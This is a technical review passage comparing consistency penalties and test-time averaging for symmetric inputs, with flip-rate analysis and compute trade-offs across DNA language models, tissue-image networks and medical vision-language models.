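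In *Caduceus*, Schiff, Kao and colleagues (2024) built two versions of a DNA language model that learns by predicting hidden letters in the human genome. One has the symmetry built in, while the other is trained with augmentation and averages its task predictions over both strands, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. Built-in symmetry lowered the pretraining loss, so the optimisation problems seen in the smaller networks do not necessarily carry over to large-scale pretraining.

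### Pretrained DNA models

Ma fine-tuned three pretrained networks, Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NT-v2), HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2, on 18 classification tasks. Ten tasks concern histone marks, which are chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA. The others concern promoters, enhancers (regions that boost the activity of genes) and splice sites, where the cell cuts the RNA copy of a gene.

The main accuracy measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Averaged over the 18 tasks, Ma's results are:

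| Network | MCC, penalty | MCC, augmentation | MCC, averaging | Flip rate, penalty | Flip rate, augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NT-v2 | 0.620 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| HyenaDNA | 0.486 | 0.457 | 0.461 | 11.3% | 10.9% |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.612 | 0.587 | 0.573 | 12.3% | 11.1% |

The penalty had a higher MCC than augmentation in 48 of the 54 combinations of task and network, and a higher MCC than averaging in 48. One of the large gains came when NT-v2 classified splice donors, the sites where an intron begins. The penalty scored 0.965, augmentation 0.941 and averaging 0.870. The main exception was HyenaDNA on splice sites, where averaging was best on all three tasks.

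Flip rates improved much less consistently. The penalty had a lower flip rate than augmentation in 33 of the 54 combinations, but its mean flip rate was slightly higher, at 11.7% compared with 11.3%. HyenaDNA on one histone mark accounts for this difference, with 42.6% of predictions flipping with the penalty and 18.6% with augmentation. Without that case, both means are 11.1%. At least one of the penalty's lowest flip rates comes from a network that had largely failed to learn its task.

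On average, the penalised networks' predictions flipped as often as the augmented networks' predictions. They should have flipped less often if the regularising effect of agreement caused the better accuracy, as Ma proposes. The accuracy gain may therefore come from something else in the training procedure.

### The missing baseline

Ma's averaging results come from networks trained without augmentation, as figures from another task, predicting gene activity in 218 cell types, show. The disagreement between strands is the same, 0.0435, for the ordinary NT-v2 network and the averaging method, because both use one set of weights. It is 0.0261 for the augmented network.

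Averaging without augmentation is a weaker baseline than the one Zhou and colleagues recommend. A network trained on only one strand may predict poorly on the other, and averaging then mixes a good prediction with a worse one. In Ma's classification tasks, augmentation alone beat averaging alone in 37 of 54 combinations. Using both could well beat using either alone.

On splice acceptors, the sites where an intron ends, averaging with NT-v2 scored an MCC of 0.777, far below the 0.923 of augmentation. Yet the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, was almost the same, at 0.994 for averaging and 0.995 for augmentation. Averaging therefore ranked the sequences nearly as well but put many of them on the wrong side of the decision threshold. One would expect this if the network gave low probabilities to splice sites on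 the unfamiliar strand. A new threshold might close much of the gap in MCC without retraining.

For gene activity, Ma's data allow a rough estimate of the missing baseline. Averaging two equally accurate predictions lowers the mean squared error by a quarter of their mean squared difference. If Ma's disagreement figure is that difference, averaging the augmented NT-v2 network should reduce its root-mean-square error from 0.709 to about 0.704:

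| Method | NT-v2 | HyenaDNA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation, single run | 0.750 | 0.734 |
| No augmentation, averaged | 0.752 | 0.727 |
| Augmentation, single run | 0.709 | 0.743 |
| Augmentation, averaged (estimate) | 0.704 | 0.732 |
| Penalty, single run | **0.680** | **0.717** |

The penalty still does better with both networks, so the missing baseline does not seem to explain its advantage on this task. Better agreement between strands again does not seem to be the cause either, at least for NT-v2, where predictions for the two strands disagreed more with the penalty (0.0538) than without it (0.0435). For HyenaDNA, the penalty did reduce the disagreement, from 0.0788 to 0.0416. Ma also reports lower error with the penalty on a profile task, predicting where copying of DNA into RNA starts.

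### How much the DNA results can support

Ma ran each experiment with a single random seed. That makes the results for individual tasks unreliable, but it can hardly explain a lead in 48 of 54 combinations. Systematic differences between the methods are a greater concern.

One such difference is tuning. Ma chose the penalty strength separately for each task to optimise accuracy, while the baselines had no corresponding setting. Trying several versions of one method and keeping the best gives that method an advantage even if the setting has no real effect, unless the final test is run on data that was not used to make the choice.

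Training with the penalty also processed both strands of every sequence at each step, while augmentation used only one. Ma did not include a control with a second view but no penalty, like the one Navas and colleagues ran for speech. Nor did Ma test the penalty together with averaging, so the results do not show whether a penalised network would still gain from averaging.

Some of the published scores are also identical to four decimal places for all three networks, which would not normally happen with different networks. For the task that combines all splice sites, the area under the precision–recall curve with averaging is 0.9967 for all three, although their MCCs are 0.861, 0.323 and 0.907. For the task of classifying enhancer types, the area is 0.5247 for all three.

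For each network and family of tasks, the correlation between the two strands' outputs after training with the penalty differs by a constant amount from the correlation after training with augmentation. For HyenaDNA, the gap is 0.0064 on all ten histone tasks, even the one where the flip rates were 42.6% and 18.6%. The pattern holds to within 0.0001 in 52 of the 54 combinations. Such regularity is unexpected in separately trained networks, and Ma does not comment on it.

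These patterns affect some conclusions more than others. On splice sites, DNABERT-2 has a higher mean area with averaging than with the penalty, but only because of the repeated 0.9967; the penalty scores higher on the other two splice tasks. HyenaDNA also does better with averaging on splice sites, but its result does not depend on the repeated value, because averaging also scores higher on the other two tasks and in all three MCCs. Until someone explains or corrects the correlations, they are weak evidence about which method gives more consistent outputs. The MCCs are the main evidence for the penalty because they show neither pattern.

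### Using both remedies

A user can also average the predictions of a network trained with a penalty. Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020), in *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, combined a training penalty with test-time averaging in contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels to give similar representations to transformed copies of the same image and different representations to different images. A simple linear classifier then learns the labels from these representations.

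Their penalty works with continuous transformations, such as changes in brightness. Instead of running the network on a second copy, it measures how quickly the representation changes as the brightness setting changes. For two random settings α and α′, it penalises

[rate of change at α × (α′ − α)]²

which approximates the squared difference between the two representations along a randomly chosen direction. If the rate is 0.5 and the settings differ by 0.2, the estimated difference is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.01. One run of the network is enough to estimate the difference for many values of α′. The method cannot handle a mirror reflection, because there is no continuous setting between an image and its reflection.

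Foster and colleagues average the representations of many transformed copies of an image at test time, before classification. They prove that, for a fixed linear classifier, the expected loss does not increase as the number of random copies grows. They advise against averaging during training because it would weaken the signal that teaches the network which images are alike, and would require extra computation at every step.

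With a contrastive method called MoCo v2, they report these accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty or averaging | 52.3% | 57.9% |
| Penalty | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Penalty and averaging over 40 copies | 60.6% | 64.4% |

Adding averaging to the penalty gained 6.5 and 5.5 points, much more than the penalty had gained on its own. These results do not include averaging without the penalty, but Foster and colleagues tested that with another contrastive method, SimCLR. The penalty gave a clear benefit there even when they averaged over many copies.

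The benefits of the penalty and averaging overlapped less here than in the photograph experiments of Botev and colleagues. One likely reason is that the penalty covered only changes in colour, while averaging also covered crops and reflections, so it could remove variation that the penalty did not address. The representations also came from training without labels, so the penalty may have improved them in ways that averaging could not.

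Randomised smoothing with Jeong and Shin's penalty also combines the two remedies, and more recent work on DNA has begun to combine consistency terms with built-in symmetry. *Explicit Dynamic Cross-Strand Interactions for DNA Sequence Language Modeling* introduces CrossDNA, a model with two branches that exchange information between the strands. It preserves reverse-complement symmetry and adds consistency constraints from a teacher branch. These constraints are meant to stabilise what the model learns from the context on each strand, not to make the aligned predictions for the two strands agree, since a penalty on their difference would always be zero in an exactly symmetric network.

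### An experiment that would settle the question

On photographs, averaging predicted better than a single run of a penalised network, while in Ma's DNA results the penalty predicted better than a weaker form of averaging. These results don't contradict each other. A DNA experiment that included the missing combinations could show whether the penalty still predicts better than the stronger form of averaging.

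It would start from the same pretrained network and train it in three ways. All three would process both strands of every sequence at each step, so that none benefited from an extra view:

| Training | Single run | Averaged over both strands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label on both strands, no penalty | A | B |
| Label on both strands, with penalty | C | D |
| Label on one strand, with penalty (Ma's objective) | E | F |

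Comparing B with C would show whether averaging an augmented network's predictions works better than using a single prediction from a penalised one. Comparing B with D would show whether the penalty adds anything for a user who averages anyway. Comparing A with C would isolate the effect of comparing the predictions, which Ma's experiments mix with the effect of the second strand. The last row would show whether it matters that Ma attaches the label to only one strand.

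Each method would need the same number of tuning runs. If the penalised networks are tuned over five values of λ, the others should be tuned over five values of another useful setting, such as the learning rate. These settings and the decision threshold should be chosen on validation data, with separate thresholds for single and averaged predictions. Otherwise averaging could do worse because the threshold doesn't suit averaged predictions, as seems to have happened on splice acceptors.

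Ten random seeds, as Zhou and colleagues used, would be enough to detect moderate differences. If MCC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two ten-run means has a standard error of about 0.009. The penalty's average lead over augmentation in Ma's results is 0.032, and a lead of that size would be clear even on a single task. A difference as small as the 0.4 points between averaging alone and both remedies on CIFAR-100 would be detectable only across many tasks.

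The test set should contain each sequence in both orientations, with results reported separately for each. A penalised network trained with labels on only one strand may still predict better on that strand, and averaging the results would hide this. Reporting cross-entropy loss along with MCC would also help, because averaging the predictions from both orientations is guaranteed to improve on their average loss but not on their average accuracy.

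## What a flip rate shows and what it hides

Ma's penalised networks were more accurate than the augmented ones, but their predictions flipped about as often. This can happen because a flip rate measures how consistent a network's predictions are, which is only indirectly related to whether they are correct. Researchers also count flips in different ways, so the same predictions can produce very different rates.

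### Ways of counting

For DNA, counting flips is simple because Ma has only two predictions per sequence to compare. With more than two views, the researcher has to choose which predictions to compare. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ask a medical model the same yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray in several wordings. Their pair-level rate is the share of paraphrases whose answer differs from the answer to the original question. Their question-level rate is the share of questions with at least one such paraphrase.

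Both rates use the original wording as the reference, so it matters which wording gets the unusual answer. Suppose a question has four paraphrases, and four of the five wordings get the same answer:

| Rate for this question | A paraphrase is the odd one out | The original is the odd one out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair-level | 25% | 100% |
| Question-level | 100% | 100% |
| All pairs of wordings | 40% | 40% |

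The choice of reference may matter little for ranking models. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) counted disagreements between all pairs on 500 questions, and the result had a correlation of 0.94 with the paper's usual rate and ranked the models in the same order. The number of paraphrases is a bigger problem for the question-level rate. If each paraphrase independently has a 10% probability of changing the answer, the question-level rate is 19% with two paraphrases and 34% with four.

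*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces ImageNet-P, a test set of frame sequences made from photographs. In one type of sequence, the photograph slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and the flip probability is the share of frames after the first whose predicted class differs from that of the previous frame. If the prediction changes once in 31 frames, at frame 11, the flip probability is 1/30, or 3%. Comparing every frame with the first would give 21/30, or 70%. Hendrycks and Dietterich use that comparison when the frames differ only in random noise, since those frames have no natural order. Their flip rate is a network's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, so it is not comparable with Ma's.

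Other measures use the outputs themselves. Ma reports the correlation between the outputs for the two strands, which can contradict the flip rate. If a network gives three promoters probabilities of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 on one strand and 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 on the other, the correlation is perfect but every prediction flips. If the probabilities are instead 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 on one strand and 0.11, 0.10 and 0.11 on the other, the correlation is zero but no prediction flips.

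Sadanandan and Behzadan also measure how much the log-odds of "yes" against "no" change when a question is reworded. In one case the log-odds fell from 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" to −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?", which flipped the answer from "yes" to "no". A fall from 8.75 to 0.5 would be nearly as large, but a flip rate would not count it because the answer would still be "yes".

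### The least error that a flip rate allows

If a transformation leaves the correct label unchanged, two different predicted classes cannot both be right. Every flip therefore includes at least one error:

error rate on original inputs + error rate on transformed inputs ≥ flip rate

When the labels and the data are symmetric, both views are equally likely and the two error rates are equal, so

error rate ≥ ½ × flip rate

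In Ma's results, one penalised HyenaDNA network's predictions flip on 42.6% of sequences. If both strands are equally likely, the network must be wrong at least 21.3% of the time, a bound that can be calculated without labels. The same reasoning applies to larger orbits. If the eight views of a tissue patch split five to three between two classes, at least three of the eight predictions are wrong.

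With two classes, exactly one of the two predictions in a flip is wrong, which gives an exact formula:

error rate = ½ × flip rate + share of inputs where both views are wrong

The flip rate doesn't measure the last term, so a network with a low flip rate can have any error rate up to 100%. The bound also depends on the symmetry of the data. A network that is always right on the strand the user supplies and always wrong on the other has a flip rate of 100%, but it makes no errors on that user's inputs.

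### Corrections and corruptions

Comparing accuracy before and after a change can hide most of what happened, because corrections (wrong predictions that become right) and corruptions (right ones that become wrong) cancel. For N inputs,

change in accuracy = (corrections − corruptions) / N

With two classes, the flip rate is (corrections + corruptions) / N. Accuracy can therefore stay the same while many answers change, if the two counts are equal. With more classes, some flips replace one wrong answer with another and don't affect accuracy.

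In *TIVS*, Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the feature vectors that represent an image inside a vision-language model and asked it 64 yes-or-no questions. The total answered correctly was 50 with and without the shuffle, but four answers changed, so there must have been two corrections and two corruptions. On 192 questions, three shuffles changed 4.69% of the answers on average but lowered accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, which works out at about 4.3 corrections and 4.7 corruptions per shuffle. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, reports the same pattern for swaps of easily confused words, which changed around fifty answers on each language model with almost no net effect on accuracy.

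Models compressed to save memory show the pattern on a larger scale, although compression changes the network and not its input. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which proposed counting flips for compressed models, points out that it is surprising for as many answers to become right as become wrong. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only one time in three. If a model is 70% accurate and 10% of its answers change at random, seven answers should become wrong for every one that becomes right, and accuracy should fall by six points. Equal numbers suggest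 that the changes are mostly close calls between two options, one of them right.

The counts also determine how precisely a test can measure a change in accuracy. Singh uses a standard formula for the number of questions needed to show that two models differ by less than 2 percentage points, with an 80% chance of success if they are in fact equally accurate:

questions needed = (2.49 / 0.02)² × share of questions that are corrected or corrupted

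At the 4.69% that Qiao and colleagues observed, this is about 725 questions, nearly four times as many as they used. Their tiny average change therefore doesn't rule out an effect of a point or two.

For averaging over two equally likely views with two classes, the same counting gives the exact gain. Averaging matters only where the views disagree, and there it sides with one of them. If it sides with the right one in a share r of these cases, then

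accuracy gain = flip rate × (r − ½)

With a flip rate of 12% and r = 0.6, averaging adds 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Even with r = 1 it could add only 6, so averaging can't improve accuracy much when a network's predictions rarely flip.

### Why a low flip rate proves little

A network that gives every input the same answer has a flip rate of zero, and training can produce such a network. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained their medical model on a consistency loss alone, it answered "Yes" to every question. Its agreement was almost perfect but its accuracy fell to chance, because the loss did not reward telling a healthy lung from a diseased one.

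One of Ma's networks shows a milder collapse, even though its loss included the labels. The task is to detect the histone mark H3K4me2, and the network is DNABERT-2:

| Training | Flip rate | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | 3.1% | 0.170 |
| Augmentation | 13.3% | 0.515 |

The penalised network's flip rate is less than a quarter of the unpenalised network's, but it has learned far less about the task. Ma does not report how often it predicted each class. A network that gives nearly every sequence the same label would be consistent with both its flip rate and its MCC. For example, if half the sequences carry the mark, a network that predicts it for only 5% of them, and is right about 87% of those, has an MCC of 0.17. If either strand were equally likely to be the input, its flip rate could not exceed 10%, because each flip needs one of these rare predictions. With only one random seed,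 we cannot tell whether the penalty caused the collapse or the training run failed for some other reason.

The flip rate expected by chance depends on how often a network predicts each class. If it predicts one of two classes with frequency q, two independent predictions would differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 50% but only 9.5% when q is 5%. A flip rate of 9% would therefore indicate good consistency in the first case and almost none beyond chance in the second.

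A network can also be consistent because it ignores part of its input. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each X-ray with a blank grey image. MedGemma-27B, whose answers flipped on 9.4% of the questions about whether a finding was present, gave the same answer without the X-ray 85.0% of the time. The smaller MedGemma-4B had a flip rate of 18.2% and kept only 66.4% of its answers. This suggests that some of the larger model's consistency comes from guessing from the question's wording. The pattern is not general, though. CheXagent flipped most often (28.1%) but kept 71.2% of its answers, more than MedGemma-4B. Across all the questions from the same hospital, the larger MedGemma also flipped more often than the smaller one.

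Networks that use their input can also be stable and wrong. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes, such as slight blur and a two-degree rotation, to retinal scans. Seven networks kept their predicted class 91–94% of the time but were only 57–66% accurate. Some of the stability was an artefact, because the scans were so small that the rotation left every pixel unchanged. Some of the error arose because certain diseases were rare in the training data, so the networks seldom predicted them, whether or not the scan had been changed.

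### Is averaging masking or the aim?

Averaging over a full orbit brings the flip rate to zero by construction. Ma therefore leaves flip rates out of the results for averaging, and describes the method as "masking the underlying model's inconsistency". Even a network with random weights would score zero, so the score does not measure what the network has learned. A user who sees only an averaged probability of 0.65 cannot tell whether the two strands gave 0.9 and 0.4 or agreed on 0.65. Tools that call the network directly still get its inconsistent predictions.

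Defenders of averaging reply that users want a prediction that doesn't depend on an arbitrary orientation. Chen and colleagues, citing Elesedy and Zaidi, call averaging "the optimal strategy to enforce invariance". With the penalty, an average of 11.7% of predictions still flipped in Ma's classification tasks. Averaging doesn't have to hide the disagreement either, because the software has already computed both predictions and can report the gap between them as a warning, which a single run of a penalised network cannot do.

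A flipped prediction may be a less useful warning of error than low confidence. Kalita and Singh compared the two ways of spotting a network's errors by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 16 combinations of image network and dataset, the network's confidence on the unaltered image scored 0.876, and the share of altered copies that kept the predicted class scored 0.700. This share did add information when the confidence was misleading, as with noisy images and deliberate attacks.

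The masking objection therefore matters when someone uses the network without averaging. Someone who uses only the averaged prediction has no reason to prefer a network with a lower single-run flip rate, even a rate of zero, unless its averaged predictions are also more accurate.

### Corrections and corruptions in tissue images

Chen and colleagues measured both sides of this balance on tissue images. They tested nine networks pretrained on such images, six general-purpose networks and one network with all eight symmetries built in. For the first fifteen, they froze the pretrained weights and trained only a linear classifier on top, using one view of each patch and five random seeds. They then compared the prediction for the patch as supplied with the average prediction over its eight views.

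The four datasets differ in difficulty. TCGA-UT has 31 classes of tissue from many organs and 40,900 test patches. Two versions of a colorectal dataset have nine classes each, one with the colours of the stain standardised and one without. MHIST has two classes of colorectal polyp and only 977 test patches. The accuracies are balanced, meaning that each class counts equally however many patches it has:

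| Dataset | Networks | Single run | Gain from averaging (points) | Corrections per corruption | Predictions unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCGA-UT | Tissue | 73.8% | 0.50 | 1.42 | 95.6% |
| | General | 46.4% | 1.98 | 1.74 | 83.0% |
| Colorectal, standardised | Tissue | 94.0% | 0.29 | 2.15 | 98.7% |
| | General | 89.1% | 0.93 | 1.66 | 96.2% |
| Colorectal, unstandardised | Tissue | 86.9% | 0.30 | 1.38 | 97.2% |
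| | General | 74.3% | 0.64 | 1.35 | 93.1% |
| MHIST | Tissue | 77.3% | 0.11 | 1.06 | 96.5% |
| | General | 76.1% | 1.56 | 1.48 | 92.7% |

Averaging raised accuracy in 50 of the 60 combinations of network and dataset. The mean gain was 0.30 points for tissue networks and 1.28 for general-purpose ones. Overall, averaging corrected 1.6 wrong predictions for every correct one it made wrong. For the tissue networks, only TCGA-UT shows a clear gain, since the 95% confidence intervals on the other three datasets include zero.

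The TCGA-UT rows also show that many flips don't affect accuracy. Averaging changed 17% of the general-purpose networks' predictions. It raised balanced accuracy by 1.98 points, with 1.74 corrections for every corruption. If we treat balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy, we can estimate that averaging corrected about 5% of predictions and corrupted about 3%. The other changed predictions, about 10% of the total, went from one wrong class to another.

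Other changes affected accuracy much more than averaging did. The tissue networks lost 7.2 points without standardised stain colours. Training all the weights of the general-purpose networks with random rotations and reflections raised their mean single-run accuracy from 71.5% to 79.9% and reduced the gain from averaging to 0.80 points. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the tissue networks this way, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from how they were adapted to the task.

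The gains also disappeared when the team made predictions for whole slides instead of single patches. A slide contains hundreds or thousands of patches, and another network pools their representations into one prediction. On lymph-node slides, averaging each patch's eight representations before pooling changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in either direction, at 95% confidence across six pretrained networks. On prostate biopsies, a score for agreement with the correct grade was 0.901 with averaging and 0.905 without.

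Pooling already averages out most of the small differences between orientations. With one of the tissue networks, only about 0.1% of patches would have changed class. The pooling network weighted these patches heavily, but they were too few to change the slide's result.

### Margin and movement

Chen and colleagues' finding that flips depend mainly on the margin comes from comparing it with how far the representations move when the patch turns. If i and j are the two likeliest classes, w and β are the classifier's weights and biases, and z is the representation of the supplied view, the margin is

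m = [(wᵢ − wⱼ) · z + βᵢ − βⱼ] / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

They also measured the spread s, which is the standard deviation of the eight views along the direction that crosses this boundary. If m is smaller than s, they count the orbit as straddling the boundary. Here the AUROC measures how well each quantity separates the patches whose predicted class changes under averaging from the others:

| Quantity | AUROC |
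| --- | --- |
| Margin divided by spread | 0.954 |
| Margin | 0.947 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.925 |
| Spread across the boundary | 0.586 |
| Similarity of the eight representations | 0.568 |

The margin predicts flips almost perfectly, while the amount of movement predicts them only slightly better than guessing. Most of the tissue networks were pretrained to produce similar outputs for altered copies of a patch, but their orbits were hardly tighter than those of the general-purpose networks. The average similarity between views, where 1 means that all eight representations point in the same direction, was 0.953 for tissue networks and 0.942 for general-purpose ones. Yet on TCGA-UT, only 9.9% of the tissue networks' orbits straddled a boundary, compared with 33.9% for the others.

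Among the patches that changed class, neither margin nor entropy predicted much better than chance whether the change corrected an error or introduced one (AUROC about 0.56).

Kalita and Singh prove a related limit for logits. A prediction can flip only if the gap between its two highest logits is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. In the promoter pair, logits of (1.1, −1.1) might move to (−0.2, 0.2). That change has a length of 1.84, and √2 × 1.84 = 2.6. This is more than the original gap of 2.2, so the limit allows the flip. The gap can be calculated from a single run. Among images with similar gaps, Kalita and Singh found that the size of the logit change barely separated right predictions from wrong ones (AUROC 0.515).

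Reducing movement can still help. Movement can be necessary for a flip and still predict flips poorly, if most patches move by similar amounts while their margins vary widely. The network with built-in symmetry makes stable predictions because it shrinks each orbit almost to a point. Stability depends on the margin divided by the spread, so halving the spread should help as much as doubling the margin.

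### Penalising outputs or representations

These results suggest that a penalty on outputs is better aimed at flips than a penalty on representations. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, the boundary is the vertical axis, and the difference between the logits is twice the horizontal coordinate:

| Two views | Squared distance between representations | Symmetric KL between outputs | Flip |
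| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | 36 | 0 | No |
| (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.92 | Yes |

A penalty on the squared distance would fall mostly on the harmless pair, because it counts movement along the boundary as much as movement across it. Symmetric KL ignores movement that leaves the outputs unchanged. For small changes in the logits, it also gives the most weight to inputs near the boundary.

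But an output penalty does not directly increase the margin relative to the spread. Halving every logit in the second pair lowers its symmetric KL from 0.92 to 0.24, but the prediction still flips. The task loss limits this shrinkage by rewarding confident correct predictions, though it may not prevent it entirely. This could be one reason Ma's penalty did not lower the average flip rate.

A penalty on representations makes more sense before the classifier exists. Foster and colleagues trained their representations before fitting any classifier, so they could not know where the decision boundaries would be. Reducing how far representations move in any direction offers some protection wherever a boundary ends up.

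Chen and colleagues tested neither kind of penalty, so the case for penalising outputs rests on the geometry. A direct test would fine-tune the same tissue network with each penalty and measure accuracy, margin and spread as well as flips. Flips alone could not show whether a penalty had tightened the orbits, widened the margins or pushed the network towards giving every patch the same answer.

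## What each approach costs to run

Averaging over eight orientations raised the tissue networks' accuracy by only 0.30 points on average and required eight network runs per patch. A consistency penalty needs one run per prediction but adds computation to training. Which method uses less computation overall depends mainly on how many predictions users will need.

### Computation, waiting time and memory

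A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and averaging over K views takes K forward passes. That means 2 passes for a DNA sequence and its reverse complement, 8 for a square tissue patch, and 30 or 128 for the sets of flips, crops and other changes that Shanmugam and colleagues used on photographs.

The waiting time may grow much less than the computation, because the views are independent and a graphics card can process them all in one batch. Eight views may take little longer than one if the card would otherwise be partly idle, but on a fully occupied card each averaged input uses capacity that could have processed eight ordinary ones. Running the views one after another keeps the peak load at that of a single run, as Li and colleagues point out, but the user then waits K times as long.

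Preparing the views also takes time. *AMAuT* (2025) presents an audio network that averages its predictions for a recording and two time-shifted copies. The CPU makes the copies, so the total time also depends on how quickly it can supply the GPU.

Test-time averaging needs only one copy of the weights, however many views the user runs. The largest tissue networks that Chen and colleagues tested have 1.1 billion parameters, which take up about 2.2 GB at 16 bits each. The intermediate results take up more memory with each added view only if the views run together. Training needs more memory because the program has to keep the intermediate results for each view until it has computed the gradients. If both DNA strands go through the network at every step, roughly half as many different sequences fit into a batch.

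### What the penalty adds to training

In training, a backward pass follows each forward pass and computes the gradients. A common estimate is that it costs as much as two forward passes, because each layer needs one set of multiplications for the gradient of its inputs and another for the gradient of its weights. Under that assumption, ordinary training on one view costs three forward passes per example and epoch (one epoch is one pass through the training set). A penalty on two views adds the following:

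| Role of the second view | Extra forward passes per example and epoch |
| --- | --- |
| Receives gradients | 3 |
| Only supplies a fixed target | 1 |
| Already part of the training batch | 0 |

Ma's penalty roughly doubles the computation for training because it sends gradients through both strands. Averaging doubles the computation for each prediction. The speech method *CR-CTC* also roughly doubles training computation, because both views receive gradients even though its targets are fixed.

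The third case applies to Botev and colleagues, who say their penalty adds no computation. Their training already used up to 16 copies of each photograph, and comparing the predictions takes almost no work. However, an epoch with eight copies of each photograph takes eight times as much computation as an epoch with one. The penalty adds just as little computation for anyone who follows Zhou and colleagues' advice on DNA, because their augmented training already puts both strands of every sequence into each batch.

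### When the penalty pays for itself

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a DNA model on 100,000 sequences for 3 epochs, and the second strand receives gradients. The penalty adds

100,000 × 3 × 3 = 900,000 forward passes

Averaging over K views costs K − 1 extra passes per query, so

queries needed to repay the penalty = extra training passes / (K − 1)

This gives 900,000 queries if the alternative is averaging over two strands. For tissue patches, with the same number of examples and epochs, it gives about 129,000 queries if the alternative is averaging over eight views. Other training arrangements change the result:

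| Training with the penalty | Extra passes | Queries to repay, 2 views | Queries to repay, 8 views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second view receives gradients | 900,000 | 900,000 | 129,000 |
| Second view is a fixed target | 300,000 | 300,000 | 43,000 |
| Both views already in the batch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second view receives gradients, five values of λ tried | 8,100,000 | 8,100,000 | 1,157,000 |

The last row shows that tuning can require far more passes than the penalty itself. An ordinary training run takes 900,000 passes and a penalised run takes 1,800,000, so five penalised runs take 8,100,000 more than one ordinary run. Skipping the search for λ is risky because the best value varies between tasks. Ma got the best results at λ = 0.1 for one histone mark and at 0.5 for a profile of where transcription starts. Searching on part of the training data would take fewer passes. The difference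 between the two methods also shrinks if the ordinary network needs several runs to tune its learning rate.

For large-scale scans, training with the penalty takes less compute overall than averaging. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, so scoring it once in separate windows of 1,000 letters takes about 3.1 million queries. Avoiding averaging in one such scan saves more than three times the compute that the penalty adds to training, and three scans save enough to cover the search over λ as well. A study that classifies 20,000 sequences once would use far less compute by averaging.

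The calculation assumes that every pass costs the same, with inputs of equal length and equally expensive hardware for training and use. It also assumes that all the weights are trained. If the pretrained network stays frozen and only a small classifier learns, the program can compute the second view's features once and store them, as Chen and colleagues did for all eight views of their test patches. This reduces the extra computation from 900,000 passes to about 100,000, but a small classifier is less able to correct the network's inconsistency.

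Another assumption is that both methods are equally accurate, although averaging did better on photographs. A user who also averages the penalised network's predictions needs the extra computation for both methods, so the penalty saves no computation.

Users of a closed model cannot add a consistency penalty to its training loss, so there is no break-even point to calculate. Some owners offer fine-tuning on customers' labelled examples, but if the service accepts only inputs and labels, users can augment the data but cannot add a loss that compares two predictions. They can still average predictions over K transformed copies of an input, at K times the fee for a single query.

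### Using fewer views

The first few views bring most of the benefit. For squared error, averaging K different views drawn at random from an orbit of N gives, on average, this share of the improvement from averaging all of them:

1 − (N − K) / (K(N − 1))

With eight views in the orbit, averaging two gives 57% of the improvement from averaging all eight, and averaging four gives 86%. Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect on accuracy using only the original patch and its three flipped versions. Averaged over the four datasets, these four views gained 0.26 points for the tissue networks, compared with 0.30 for all eight, and 0.94 points for the general-purpose networks, compared with 1.28.

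Learned weights can also reduce the number of views, since a user can skip any view with a weight of zero. Replacing a large network with a small one and averaging its predictions over many views, as with MobileNetV2 on flowers, saves memory but not necessarily computation. MobileNetV2 needs about 0.3 billion operations per image, so 30 views take about 9 billion, while one run of the larger ResNet-50 takes about 4.1 billion.

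Averaging over crops can avoid most of the repeated work. Nearly all of ResNet-50's computation goes into turning the photograph into a grid of features, and the final classification step takes only 0.002 billion operations. Li and colleagues therefore crop the grid instead of the photograph and repeat only the final step. Ten crops of the photograph would take about 41 billion operations, whereas three versions of the grid take 4.093 billion, 0.1% more than a single prediction. The choice of crops still matters, because random crops of the grid made the network less accurate than it was without averaging.

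The trick does not work for rotations and reflections. ResNet-50 averages the features over all positions before it classifies them, so rotating or reflecting the feature grid does not change the prediction. To find out how the network responds to a rotated image, the user has to run the whole network on that image.

### Averaging only the uncertain inputs

Averaging leaves most predictions unchanged, so most of the extra runs are unnecessary. Chen and colleagues tested a rule for skipping them. The program first runs the network on the original patch and calculates the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the network is confident. If the entropy exceeds a set fraction of its maximum, the program runs the other seven views and averages the predictions. Otherwise it keeps the first prediction.

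On TCGA-UT, the dataset with 31 tissue classes, a threshold of 25% of the maximum sent 21% of patches to averaging. The tissue networks still gained 0.43 points, or about 85% of the full 0.50. The average cost per patch was

0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × 8 ≈ 2.5 forward passes

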